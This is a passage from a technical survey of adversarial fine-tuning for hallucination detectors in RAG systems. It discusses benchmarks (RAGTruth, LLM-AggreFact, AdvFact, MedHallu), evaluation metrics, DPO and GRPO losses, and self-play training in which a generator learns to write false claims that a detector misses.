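# Adversarial fine-tuning of hallucination detectors and its effect on unseen kinds of hallucination

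## What a hallucination detector does and what counts as an unseen hallucination

A hallucination detector is a model that reads a source document and a claim and decides whether the document supports the claim. Developers use detectors to check the output of large language models, which sometimes add things that their sources do not contain. The problem persists in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches documents and the language model has to answer from them. In *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 17,790 RAG responses and found that 43.1% contained at least one unsupported or contradicted passage.

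Adversarial fine-tuning further trains a detector on false claims selected or produced because the detector gets them wrong. This is expected to make the detector harder to fool with similar claims. It may or may not also help the detector catch kinds of errors that were absent from its training. The two improvements are easy to confuse because either can raise a test score.

### The task

Take an invented passage:

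> The town museum opened in 1987. In 2019 it sold a seventeenth-century sea chart to the collector Anna Visser and spent the money on a new roof.

Here are four claims about it.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The sale of an old chart paid for the museum's new roof. | Faithful |
| In 2019 the museum sold a seventeenth-century globe to Anna Visser. | Hallucinated: swapped entity |
| In 2019 Anna Visser sold a seventeenth-century sea chart to the museum. | Hallucinated: reversed relation |
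| In 2019 the museum sold a sea chart to Anna Visser, who lives in Rotterdam. | Hallucinated: unsupported addition |

The faithful claim shares few words with the passage, and the reversed relation uses only words from it, so a detector that relied on shared vocabulary would get both wrong. The Rotterdam claim might be true, but the passage does not support it. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) separates faithfulness, which is support from the given source, from factuality, which is agreement with what is known about the world. Only faithfulness matters here, so the claim is a hallucination. Niu and colleagues follow the same rule. If a response states without any basis that a restaurant takes credit cards, their annotators mark the statement as hallucinated and tag it as possibly true.

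*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) writes the task as a conditional probability, *P*(*y* | *doc*, *c*), where *doc* is the source document, *c* is the claim, and *y* is 1 for a hallucinated claim and 0 for a faithful one. The paper's detector also outputs the hallucinated words, and one version writes out its reasoning. Many other detectors produce a single score and compare it with a fixed threshold to reach a verdict. The decision boundary is where the verdict changes in the space of document-claim pairs.

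### How detectors work

The older design is the entailment classifier, which decides whether one text follows from another. Researchers had large datasets for this task before hallucination by language models became a practical concern. AlignScore, a well-known detector of this type, has 355 million parameters and was trained on 4.7 million examples. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) argue in *MiniCheck* that such models struggle when a claim combines several facts or when the evidence for it is spread across several sentences.

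The paper's own system is one of a newer family of small checkers fine-tuned to compare claims with documents. Its largest version has 770 million parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them synthetic. Its average balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) was 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4, then a leading model. Running the 13,000-item test cost about 24 cents with the small checker and $107 with GPT-4.

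A language model can also reason in writing before it gives a verdict, which helps. When Huang and Lane (2026) turned on reasoning for the small model Qwen3-4B in *SHAM-Bench*, its F1 (explained below) for locating hallucinated words rose from 0.298 to 0.442. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter detector to explain each verdict. Part of its training reward depended on whether the explanation led a weaker, untuned model to the right label.

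The remaining design checks a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of having a second model read the text. A classifier looks in these activations for signs that the output departs from the source. *LatentAudit* (2026), a recent example, monitors the generator's own hidden states and so avoids sending private documents to an outside service. Belikova and Rykov point out that such methods need access to an open model and are often tied to one architecture or checkpoint. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) finds that these detectors do not carry over to data unlike the data they were developed on, and recommends tuning them on one dataset and testing them on another.

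### Why the training errors are mostly synthetic

Human labels are expensive. Niu and colleagues paid annotators with relevant degrees $25 an hour, had two of them read every response independently, and added a third review when the two differed considerably. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) spent about four minutes on each of 344 suspicious benchmark examples, and their annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of them. Errors from better language models cost more to collect, because annotators have to read more text to find each one. In RAGTruth, 66% of the responses from Mistral-7B contained a hallucination, compared with 14% of those from GPT-4. Tang, Laban and Durrett note that the existing collections of real errors are largely reserved for testing.

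Researchers therefore create errors deliberately, for example by altering a correct text. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, gave GPT-4o correct outputs and definitions of 11 hallucination types and had it insert matching errors. After automatic filtering, they had about 90,000 examples. The MiniCheck method can instead keep the claim and alter the document. GPT-4 writes a document in which each fact in the claim depends on two sentences, then writes another version without one of those sentences, so that the new version no longer supports the claim.

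Either way, the label records what the procedure was meant to produce. When Xu and colleagues checked a sample of their filtered errors by hand, 66% met the type definition and the other criteria. Niu and colleagues warn that artificial hallucinations can also differ substantially from natural ones, which is one reason they collected real ones.

### The min-max objective

The standard formula for adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label, *f* a classifier with parameters θ, and *L* a loss that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Training then aims at

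$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each image, the inner part searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that increases the classifier's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the parameters to make the average of these worst-case losses as low as possible. The label *y* stays fixed throughout because the size limit keeps each change barely visible, and a barely visible change does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

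There is no such guarantee for claims, because a small edit can change whether a claim is faithful to its source. One RAGTruth source, on ultrasound scans in pregnancy, gives weeks 20 to 32 as the best time for a 3D scan and weeks 24 to 30 as the time for the best pictures. A response that promised the best pictures between weeks 20 and 32 counts as an evident conflict with the source, but changing those numbers to 24 and 30 would make it faithful. Conversely, a paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a claim without changing its label. We can therefore infer very little from the number of altered words about whether the old label still holds.

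For a detector, the search has to be limited by meaning. Write *H*(*d*) for the set of claims that document *d* does not support, and *c*⁺ for a claim that it does support. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(d,\,c^{+})}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(d,c^{+}),\,0\big)+\max_{c\in H(d)} L\big(f_\theta(d,c),\,1\big)\Big]$$

The term for faithful claims is essential. Without it, a detector that called everything hallucinated would reach the minimum at once.

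Nobody can list *H*(*d*), and deciding whether a claim belongs to it is the problem the detector is meant to solve. Practical methods use a validity check instead, and they replace the exact maximum with something easier to compute, such as a fixed set of hard negatives (false claims that closely resemble faithful ones) or, in self-play, a generator that learns to fool the detector. These substitutes limit what the training guarantees. If the search only swaps entities, the detector trains against the worst entity swaps the search could find, and the objective does not cover reversed relations. Any improvement on reversed relations must come from something more general that the detector learned about comparing a claim with its source.

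### What can be new in a test set

Suppose a team fine-tunes a detector on entity swaps that one language model inserted into news summaries. A later test can differ from this training data in several ways.

| What is new | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Attack | Entity swaps in news summaries, from a new search aimed at the finished detector |
| Hallucination type | Reversed relations in news summaries |
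| Dataset or domain | Entity swaps in summaries of medical records |
| Task | Entity swaps in answers to questions |
| Text generator | Entity swaps that a different language model inserted into news summaries |
| Origin of the errors | Mistakes that a model made on its own while summarizing news |

Some studies change one of these at a time. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into scientific peer reviews, then tested them on errors that two other models had inserted using the same taxonomy and procedure. On the first of its three tasks, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This is good evidence that the detectors transfer to new text generators, but it doesn't show whether they transfer to new hallucination types, because training and testing used the same types.

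Most tests change several things at once. Huang and Lane evaluated a detector that Niu and colleagues had fine-tuned on RAGTruth. Its F1 for locating hallucinated words was 0.835 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.323 on those of FaithBench, another summarization dataset. The task is nominally the same, but the documents, the models that wrote the summaries, the annotation rules and the share of hallucinated text all differ, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them. A new task can also bring an unfamiliar format. AlignScore flagged too many sentences in texts written from structured data, and Huang and Lane suspect that its training data contained no such records.

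Much of the data used to train detectors is synthetic, so it matters whether what they learn carries over to natural errors. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that training on labelled examples gave detectors a much larger advantage on HaluEval, a benchmark of synthetic errors, than on errors that had arisen naturally in RAG. One plausible explanation is that synthetic errors contain traces of how they were made, and a detector can learn to recognise those traces instead of comparing the text with its source.

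"Unseen type" is the hardest of these labels to apply, because it depends on the taxonomy used. The globe and the reversed sale from the museum example would both count as contradictions of the input in the taxonomy of Xu and colleagues. FAVA-Bench, another benchmark, has separate categories for entity errors and relation errors. Belikova and Rykov compared many such taxonomies and found that their categories overlap but don't match one to one. If a detector is trained on swapped entities and tested on reversed relations, the test errors are therefore an unseen type under FAVA-Bench's categories but not under those of Xu and colleagues.

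Unseen types are harder to identify when hallucinations are generated freely. Yang and colleagues deliberately gave their generator no fixed strategy for producing hallucinations, which encourages variety, but someone must then sort the output by type to know which types the detector was not trained on. The cleanest design is a leave-one-type-out test, which withholds one named type from training and tests the detector on it.

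### RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact

Much of the evidence on adversarially trained detectors comes from two benchmarks. One, RAGTruth, covers three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, describing a business from structured data and customer reviews, and summarizing news. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six language models and collected one response from each model per input. Annotators marked 14,289 hallucinated spans (the exact stretches of text at fault) and sorted them into evident conflict, subtle conflict, evident baseless information and subtle baseless information. Two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans.

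According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), RAGTruth leaves many hallucinated spans unmarked, so when a detector catches one of them, it counts as a false alarm. A revised version, RAGTruth++, re-annotates 408 samples.

Tang, Laban and Durrett assembled LLM-AggreFact from ten existing datasets, which cover summaries, answers written from retrieved documents, and claims matched with evidence after they were written. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* lists 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact because the maintainers later added RAGTruth. Each item has one or more documents, a claim, and a human judgment of whether the documents support the claim. Most of the claims come from language models, and nobody planted errors in them.

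Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, 11 of them from LLM-AggreFact, and judged 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the errors and removed the ambiguous cases, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine models. Differences of a point or two on the uncleaned data are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

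Both benchmarks can test detectors on natural errors, and LLM-AggreFact can also test them across datasets and tasks, but neither is enough to show how well a detector handles unseen types of hallucination. LLM-AggreFact's labels record only whether a claim has support. RAGTruth's labels include types, but these are so broad that the museum's globe and the reversed sale would both be conflicts. The two benchmarks also overlap, so a detector fine-tuned on RAGTruth has already trained on one of LLM-AggreFact's 11 datasets.

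### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are right, and recall is the share of hallucinations that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 can make a useless detector look better than it is. If half of 100 claims are hallucinated and a detector labels all 100 as hallucinated without reading any document, its recall is 1 because it catches every hallucination. Its precision is 0.5 because half the claims it flags are not hallucinated. Its F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67, although its accuracy is 50%.

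Macro-F1 corrects for this by averaging the F1 scores for the hallucinated and faithful classes. The rule that flags everything finds no faithful claims, so it scores zero on that class and has a macro-F1 of 0.33. Seo and colleagues use macro-F1 because the classes in many benchmarks are unequal in size.

The inflation is worse where hallucinations are common. If a share *p* of the test claims is hallucinated, flagging everything gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In RAGTruth's data-to-text task, 68.6% of responses contain a hallucination, so flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.81. In the original experiments on that task, a prompted GPT-4-turbo had a recall of 100%, a precision of 64.3% and an F1 of 0.783. Despite its respectable F1, it probably did no better than flagging every response would have.

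When hallucinations are rare, a detector with high recall can still raise many more false alarms than correct ones. *HalluPeer* also tested a detector on 1,161 authentic reviews in which annotators had found 20 real hallucinations. The detector caught all 20, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. If each hallucination was in a different review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about one alarm in fourteen was correct.

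This matters for adversarial fine-tuning because the method trains a detector on large numbers of hallucinated claims. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) reports that training sets in which nearly every example is hallucinated, including adversarial ones, can make a detector flag too much and lower its overall F1. If recall rises after such training, the detector may have learned to recognize more errors, or it may just flag claims more readily. The only way to tell is to measure its performance on faithful claims.

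## Fine-tuning on a fixed set of deceptive errors

The simplest form of adversarial fine-tuning uses a static generator. Researchers collect or produce hard examples once and fine-tune the detector on them, without changing them in response to what it learns. The errors imitate one particular detector's mistakes in some studies, and are false answers that had already fooled different models in others.

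### Four edits based on one detector's mistakes

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC, a detector for news summaries, without human-labelled training data. They took sentences from CNN and Daily Mail articles and altered them by rule. They made hallucinated claims by swapping a name, number or pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". They also translated sentences into another language and back, and labelled the resulting paraphrases faithful. This produced 1,003,355 training examples.

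In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) read 140 claims that FactCC had misjudged and sorted the errors by cause to find what this training had missed. The most common cause, at 31.4%, was omitted detail. FactCC tended to flag a summary that left out something like a location, although such an omission doesn't make a claim unfaithful. Different ways of naming the same person accounted for 17.0% of the errors, replaced verbs, adjectives and nouns for 12.4%, and wrong labels in the test data for 9.8%.

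They then wrote four automatic edits that imitate some of these problems.

| Edit | Example | Label of the edited claim |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym substitution | Guests wait for a show to "end" instead of "commence" | Hallucinated |
| Numerical editing | "In October 2002" becomes "in 2011" or "before May 2003" | "In 2011": hallucinated; "before May 2003": faithful |
| Entity replacement | "Isaiah Washington" becomes "Michelle Williams" or "Isaiah" | "Michelle Williams": hallucinated; "Isaiah": faithful |
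| Syntactic pruning | A clause or prepositional phrase disappears | Faithful |

They applied each edit to six collections of claims, producing 24 diagnostic test sets, which they released as AdvFact. One collection contained sentences copied from news articles, and another contained reference summaries written by people. The other four contained model-written summaries with human labels: FaccTe (FactCC's own test set), QagsC, RankTe and FaithFact. When the researchers checked 50 edited claims of each kind by hand, between 90% and 98% had the right label. The antonyms came from a dictionary and sometimes didn't fit the context, as in an edited claim about children decorating eggs on the lawn of the "black house".

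FactCC's scores on these sets before any retraining give some indication of how well it detects unseen types. On claims derived from FaccTe, it classified 86.6% of the entity replacements correctly but only 13.0% of the antonym substitutions. Its training data had included entity swaps but no antonyms. It had also included negated sentences, which reverse a claim's meaning in much the same way, but this evidently did not help much. FactCC classified only 55.2% of numerical edits correctly, although it had trained on number swaps. The new edits also add words such as "before" and "more than", so a detector trained on one type of hallucination can still miss it when it is produced in a different way.

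### Retraining on the edits

Chen and colleagues next trained two new versions of FactCC, one on half of the original training data and the other on the same half plus 34,912 examples made with the four edits. They report that the full original dataset has more than 100 million examples, but this is probably a mistake, since Kryściński and colleagues report about one million. The added examples would then equal about 7% of the shared half, not 0.07%.

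| Test claims | Share faithful | Accuracy without the added examples | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaccTe, antonyms | 0% | 8.96% | 80.45% |
| FaccTe, pruned | 100% | 86.12% | 96.73% |
| Article sentences, unedited | 100% | 78.24% | 77.06% |
| Reference summaries, unedited | 100% | 54.17% | 58.08% |
| FaccTe, unedited | 88% | 88.27% | 88.07% |
| QagsC, unedited | 80% | 82.74% | 85.32% |
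| RankTe, unedited | 93% | 90.11% | 91.42% |
| FaithFact, unedited | 8% | 65.44% | 69.85% |
| FaithFact, pruned | 100% | 50.85% | 45.76% |

After fine-tuning, the detector caught 539 of the 670 claims altered with antonyms, up from 60. But the training examples and the diagnostic sets use the same four kinds of edit. The result shows that the detector can resist an attack it has trained on when the attack appears in new claims. Chen and colleagues did not withhold any kind of edit from training, so the experiment can't show whether training on antonyms and numbers would have helped with a kind the detector had never seen.

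The detector might also have become more likely to flag any claim, which alone would raise its score on the antonym sets, where every claim is hallucinated. The sets that contain only faithful claims test this, because every error there is a false alarm. The false alarm rate barely changed on unedited article sentences, from 21.8% to 22.9%, and fell on reference summaries from 45.8% to 41.9%. It also fell on pruned FaccTe claims, though the detector had trained on pruning. If the detector had become more likely to flag any claim, all these rates would have risen, so it must have learned something specific about antonyms.

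The results on unedited model-written summaries matter more, because nobody planted the errors in them, and the gains there are small. The retrained detector got one more claim wrong on FaccTe and 13 more right, out of 504, on QagsC. Even these accuracies overstate how well it detects errors, because most of the claims are faithful. A rule that never flagged anything would score 87.7% on FaccTe, about the same as the retrained detector, and 93.4% on RankTe, better than the detector. The detector clearly beat that rule only on QagsC, where the rule would score 79.6%.

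FaithFact has the opposite imbalance, with 92% of its claims hallucinated. Its summaries come from XSum, a news dataset in which the wording of summaries strays much further from the articles. Accuracy on it rose by 4.4 points with the added examples, but the original FactCC, trained on the full dataset, still did better at 77.32%. The more likely explanation for the gain here is that the retrained detector flags claims more readily. On FaithFact's pruned claims, which are all faithful, the full FactCC scored 38.98%, the retrained detector 45.76% and the version without added examples 50.85%. This order is reversed on the unedited claims, so the detectors that wrongly flagged more faithful claims did better when nearly every claim should be flagged. The evidence is thin, since the pruned set has only 118 claims and the retrained detector got just six fewer right than the version without added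 examples, but it is enough to doubt that the 4.4-point gain reflects better judgment.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding reference summaries to the training data, along with errors generated from them using FactCC's original rules. This raised accuracy on reference summaries from 54.17% to 78.09%, but it also made the detector accept more false claims. Accuracy fell to 4.93% on FaccTe antonyms and to 49.01% on FaithFact. Adding the adversarial examples as well brought these scores back up to 69.70% and 62.95%, while accuracy on reference summaries fell only to 75.12%. Adversarial errors may therefore be most useful alongside varied faithful claims, which would otherwise make the detector accept too many errors.

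### Errors written to match a detector's failures

Rules can only produce errors that someone knows how to program. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) also began with a detector's mistakes but used a language model to write the new errors. Its detector, MiniTruePrefixes, evaluates unfinished sentences so that it can steer a language model away from a hallucination during generation.

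After a first round of training, mostly on errors language models had made in summaries, the researchers read the detector's mistakes on a development set taken from RAGTruth. The detector tended to miss inferences that the source did not state, slightly altered details and sweeping statements. One summary described three women as facing charges of trying to join ISIS, when the article reported that charge against only one of them.

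They then asked GPT-4 for summaries with a subtle error of a specified kind. One prompt asked for a plausible inference that the document did not contain. Another asked for a wrong detail, such as a date or count, and one resulting summary overstated the size of a 120-member parliament by 50. The remaining prompts asked for an unsupported emotional or symbolic interpretation and for a false generalization that merged several facts.

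Adding these summaries to the training data raised F1 on hallucinated text from 44.7 to 47.6 on the RAGTruth test. On a test built from SummEdits, a dataset of summaries edited by language models, F1 rose from 77.5 to 78.1, which is within the reported margin of error. So the detector improved mainly on the dataset where the researchers had found its weaknesses. The RAGTruth errors arose naturally, so training on errors written by GPT-4 did help the detector find some real ones. Harary and colleagues did not compare the GPT-4 errors with an equal number of untargeted errors, and part of the gain may come from having more training data.

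### HaluCheck: deceptive answers in order of difficulty

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using errors that had already deceived other models. They called the resulting models HaluCheck. The training data came from two existing collections of questions, source passages, correct answers and hallucinated answers.

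The larger share, 9,000 examples, came from *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a medical dataset for which a language model wrote false answers to biomedical research questions. Three other models then compared each false answer with the true one, without the source, and chose the one that seemed more accurate. A false answer passed if at least one model chose it. If no candidate passed after repeated attempts, the procedure kept the one most similar to the true answer, so the dataset includes some false answers that fooled none of the three models.

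Many of these examples are also odd hallucinations. About 76% belong to a category called misinterpretation of the question. The example given for this category answers a question about vitamin C and sepsis survival by saying that vitamin C is water-soluble, which is irrelevant but could well be supported by a source. A detector trained on such examples may learn to detect unresponsive answers as well as unfaithful ones.

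The other 8,000 examples came from *HaluEval* (2023), which has 10,000 generated hallucinations for each of three tasks. HaluCheck appears to use only the question-answering part.

To rank the errors, Pandit and colleagues ran MiniCheck on each false answer and its source. MiniCheck returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the source supports the answer. Since all these answers are supposed to be false, a high score means that MiniCheck missed the error. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 0.25 as too easy and sorted the rest from low to high, so that training would go from easy errors to hard ones, an approach known as curriculum learning. The project page for *Teaching with Lies* describes the opposite order, but this would put the hardest errors first and contradicts the paper's algorithm.

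Difficulty here means difficulty for MiniCheck, not for the model in training. The errors were not especially deceptive by that standard, since even the MedHallu answers labelled hard had a median score of 0.29. A very high score is also ambiguous, because the source may actually support the answer.

### The training loss

HaluCheck learns through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model to prefer one piece of text over another. Write *x* for the prompt, which contains the source, the question and the instructions. Let *y*<sub>w</sub> be the preferred text and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected text. The model's preference between them is the difference in log-probability:

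$$m_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training. A frozen copy of the original model, π<sub>ref</sub>, has its own preference *m*<sub>ref</sub>, calculated in the same way. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The bracket measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred text. The function σ turns this into a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the loss small when that number is close to 1. The constant β sets how sensitive the loss is to this movement, and HaluCheck uses 0.1.

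The slope of this loss shows which pairs matter most during training. A pair's influence is proportional to

$$1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

At the start the two models are identical, so every pair has an influence of 0.5. The influence drops to about 0.05 if the preference has moved 30 units in the right direction, and rises to about 0.95 if it has moved 30 units in the wrong direction. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs on which the model is making little progress. But the pairs never change, so DPO cannot supply new errors once the model has learned to handle the old ones.

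Because the comparison is with the starting point, a pair can lose most of its influence while the model still prefers the false text. Suppose the original model preferred the false text by 40 units and the trained model prefers it by 10. The preference has moved by 30, so the pair's influence has fallen to 0.05. The inner maximum of the min-max objective, by contrast, would keep selecting such an error as long as it fooled the detector more than the alternatives did.

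Pandit and colleagues also leave it unclear what the two texts are. In their problem statement, they call them completions for the factual and hallucinated classes, which suggests verdicts such as "hallucinated". In their algorithm, the texts are the correct and false answers to the question. If the algorithm is right, the loss trains the model to favour true answers over false ones, and any improvement in its verdicts on other people's answers is a by-product.

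### What the ordering and the deceptive errors contributed

The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 56.6% to 78.2% on MedHallu and from 73.2% to 76.7% on HaluEval. Its precision also rose on both, so it was not simply flagging more text as hallucinated. Pandit and colleagues describe it as competitive with GPT-4o, listing F1 scores on MedHallu of 0.759 for HaluCheck and 0.737 for GPT-4o. However, Pandit, Xu and colleagues had obtained that GPT-4o score without showing GPT-4o the source, whereas HaluCheck's prompt includes the source.

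Most of the improvement on MedHallu did not depend on deceptive errors. The researchers also trained the same model on ordinary wrong answers, which they collected by asking a language model the questions and keeping the answers it got wrong. This raised accuracy to 71.7%, about 15 points of the 22-point gain. The curated hallucinations added a further 6.5 points, which is still useful.

The order of training seems to matter as well:

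| 3-billion-parameter model | F1 on MedHallu | F1 on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.499 | 0.726 |
| Random sampling | 0.694 | 0.631 |
| Easy to hard, all errors | 0.743 | 0.744 |
| Easy to hard, without scores below 0.25 | 0.759 | 0.753 |

Fine-tuning with random sampling made the model worse on HaluEval than before. The version that kept all errors but sorted them did much better than random sampling, so the difference is probably due to the ordering and not just the removal of easy errors. The hardest errors also helped. When the researchers dropped answers with scores above 0.75 in addition to those below 0.25, average F1 fell from 0.756 to 0.712. They report only one result for each setting, so it is unclear how much these numbers would vary between training runs.

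The smaller model's F1 on MedHallu rose from 0.108 to 0.664, which Pandit and colleagues treat as a success, but its accuracy was only 52.7%. About half the answers in the test are hallucinated, so flagging every answer would give almost the same F1. The published precision and F1 imply that the model flagged almost nothing before training, and that its recall then rose from about 6% to 95% while it also flagged nearly nine in ten correct answers. On HaluEval its F1 was 0.611 and its accuracy 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

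### What carried over to other data

Pandit and colleagues also trained the larger model on each dataset separately. Training on MedHallu alone lowered its accuracy on HaluEval by about 14 points from its level before fine-tuning, to 59.3%. Training on HaluEval alone raised its accuracy on MedHallu from 56.6% to 64.4%, still well short of the 78.2% it reached after training on both. Training on deceptive errors from a single source can evidently make a detector less accurate on errors from other sources.

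One such habit may be ignoring the source. Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a different detector on HaluEval and then tested it without the source passages. Its F1 on question answering fell only from 0.97 to 0.96, so it needed little beyond the question and answer to spot these errors. On summaries, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73, so it did rely on the source there.

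The same detector failed on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with evidence. Chundru and Biswas report an accuracy of 34.9% and an F1 of 0.517, and note that it labelled nearly all the claims as hallucinated. A detector that flagged every claim would get the same scores if 34.9% of the claims were hallucinated.

HaluCheck did somewhat better outside its training data. Pandit and colleagues tested the larger model without further tuning on the question-answering datasets CovidQA, PubMedQA and DROP, the last of which requires counting and arithmetic over a passage. The table also includes results that *From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same datasets for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck and the newer Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model that reasons before answering.

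| Accuracy | DROP | CovidQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before fine-tuning | 52.5% | 56.1% | 55.2% |
| HaluCheck 3B | 57.3% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 51.4% | 76.4% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 76.2% | 87.7% | 78.1% |

Accuracy rose on all three sets, by 4.8, 6.4 and 2.5 points. With 1,000 examples in each set, sampling error alone is about 1.6 points on each accuracy figure, so the gain on PubMedQA could be due to chance. Each set is half faithful and half hallucinated, so random guessing would score 50%, and HaluCheck remains close to that on two of the three. MiniCheck, the kind of model that ranked HaluCheck's training errors, was far more accurate on CovidQA and PubMedQA with about a quarter of the parameters.

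PubMedQA also resembles HaluCheck's training data. The questions in MedHallu come from PubMedQA, so more than half of the training examples share its subject and format. The main difference is how the false answers were produced, yet HaluCheck improved least on PubMedQA. The tests involve new datasets and new ways of making errors, but Pandit and colleagues did not sort the errors by type, so we can't tell whether HaluCheck got better at detecting unseen types or familiar ones in a new setting.

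The gains remain uneven with a stronger starting model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on 18,453 examples, about a third of them hallucinated. They created the errors by replacing entities, corrupting a reasoning step, making precise figures vague and removing evidence from the source, but did not select the errors for their ability to fool the detector. Macro-F1 rose by 8.8 points on HaluEval, 7.2 on RAGTruth and 4.9 on CovidQA. It barely changed on PubMedQA. On DROP it fell by 1.8 points, even though more than half of the training examples involved logic or mathematics.

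## Training a generator to fool the detector

A fixed set of errors becomes less useful for training as the detector learns to catch them. Yang and colleagues' Hallucination Self-Play (HSP) method addresses this by training the generator too. The generator learns to write false claims that the current detector often misses, the detector trains on those claims, and the generator then trains against the improved detector.

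### The training loop

Both models start as copies of the same language model. Yang and colleagues tried three, with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Training then follows these steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy to detect hallucinations, using human labels from RAGTruth.
2. Prompt another copy to write false answers to questions. This is the first generator.
3. Freeze the detector and train the generator, using the detector's verdicts to calculate its rewards.
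4. Freeze the generator and have it write new false claims. Keep the ones that the detector catches sometimes but not always.
5. Add an equal number of faithful claims and train the detector on the mixture.
6. Go back to step 3 with the new detector.

The first step depends on the version of the detector. One version only lists the hallucinated passages, so it can learn directly from RAGTruth's annotations. The other version writes out its reasoning first, which RAGTruth doesn't include, so Yang and colleagues had the base model attempt each example several times and kept the attempts that marked every passage the annotators had marked. As described, this filter rejects attempts that miss an annotated passage but not attempts that mark extra passages.

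The generator needs no fine-tuning at the start. It is prompted to write a plausible but incorrect answer that contradicts the passages or adds something they don't support, without copying sentences from them.

The questions and passages come from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The self-play rounds therefore contain no summaries or descriptions of structured data, though the detector may already have been trained on both in RAGTruth. HotpotQA also supplies a correct answer to each question, which the method uses to check its labels. HSP does not use a stronger language model, but it does rely on people, who wrote these answers and annotated RAGTruth. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe it as working without external supervision.

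Each training stage uses 10,000 samples and runs on eight A100 GPUs. The reinforcement learning stages go through their samples once, in about 39 batches of 256. The generator's stage still takes a lot of computation. If a sample is one question with its passages, the generator writes eight answers to it and the detector judges each answer ten times, for up to 800,000 judgments per stage. Yang and colleagues ran one round for the detectors that don't reason and two or three for those that do.

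### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

HSP trains both models by reinforcement learning. Each output a model produces receives a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored high. HSP uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for its mathematical model DeepSeekMath. In GRPO, the model produces several outputs for the same input and their rewards are compared, whereas some older methods train an additional network to estimate the expected reward.

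*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard formula for this comparison. If a group of *K* outputs earns rewards *r*<sub>1</sub> to *r*<sub>K</sub>, the advantage of output *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that the detector judges a hallucinated claim eight times and earns 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each incorrect one. If six verdicts are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct verdict then has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, or about 0.58, and each incorrect one has an advantage of −1.73.

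| Correct verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct verdict | Advantage of each incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the detector learns nothing from the group. When only one is correct, that verdict has a large advantage, partly because the advantage is divided by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this division gives extra weight to questions whose answers vary little. Some researchers propose removing the division, but this would reduce the influence of questions that a model rarely gets right, and those questions may be valuable for learning.

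The training objective, which the update tries to increase, is

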